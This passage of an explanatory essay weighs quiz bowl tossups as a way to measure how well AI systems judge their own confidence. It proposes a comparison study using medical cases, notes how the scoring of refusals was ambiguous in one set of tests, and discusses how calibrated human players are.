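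A direct study would run the same systems on tossups and on case histories that reveal one finding at a time, using the same source of confidence for both and comparing systems at points where their accuracy was similar. If the systems that best separated their right and wrong guesses on tossups also did so on the medical cases, tossups would be useful for screening. The study would need a fair number of systems, because with only four or five, the two rankings could easily match by luck.

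### What the format offers in return

Supporters of the format can reply that its narrowness makes errors easier to interpret. If editors have checked that each clue fits only one answer, a confident wrong answer usually reflects a limitation of the model. A test built on disputed questions would have no comparable way to show that a confident answer was wrong.

The decision to answer is also unusually clear in a tossup, because a system either buzzes or doesn't. In Moon's tests, by contrast, the main grader counted 20% of replies to the ordinary scoring-rule prompt as refusals, but more than a third of those did not refuse in their first sentence. For one model, the share of refusals was either 20% or 1%, depending on how Moon counted them.

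Ordering the clues from hard to easy also helps, because the answer stays the same throughout. With separate easy and hard questions, the tester would have to account for differences between the answers.

Unlike most subjects, quiz bowl has a ready supply of people who compete at judging whether they know enough to answer. Gor and colleagues argue that these players are more motivated than volunteers in artificial laboratory tasks, and already know the rules and the penalty for a mistake. But Sung and colleagues found that calibration varied greatly among experienced players, and warn that the choice of players can change the outcome of a comparison with machines.
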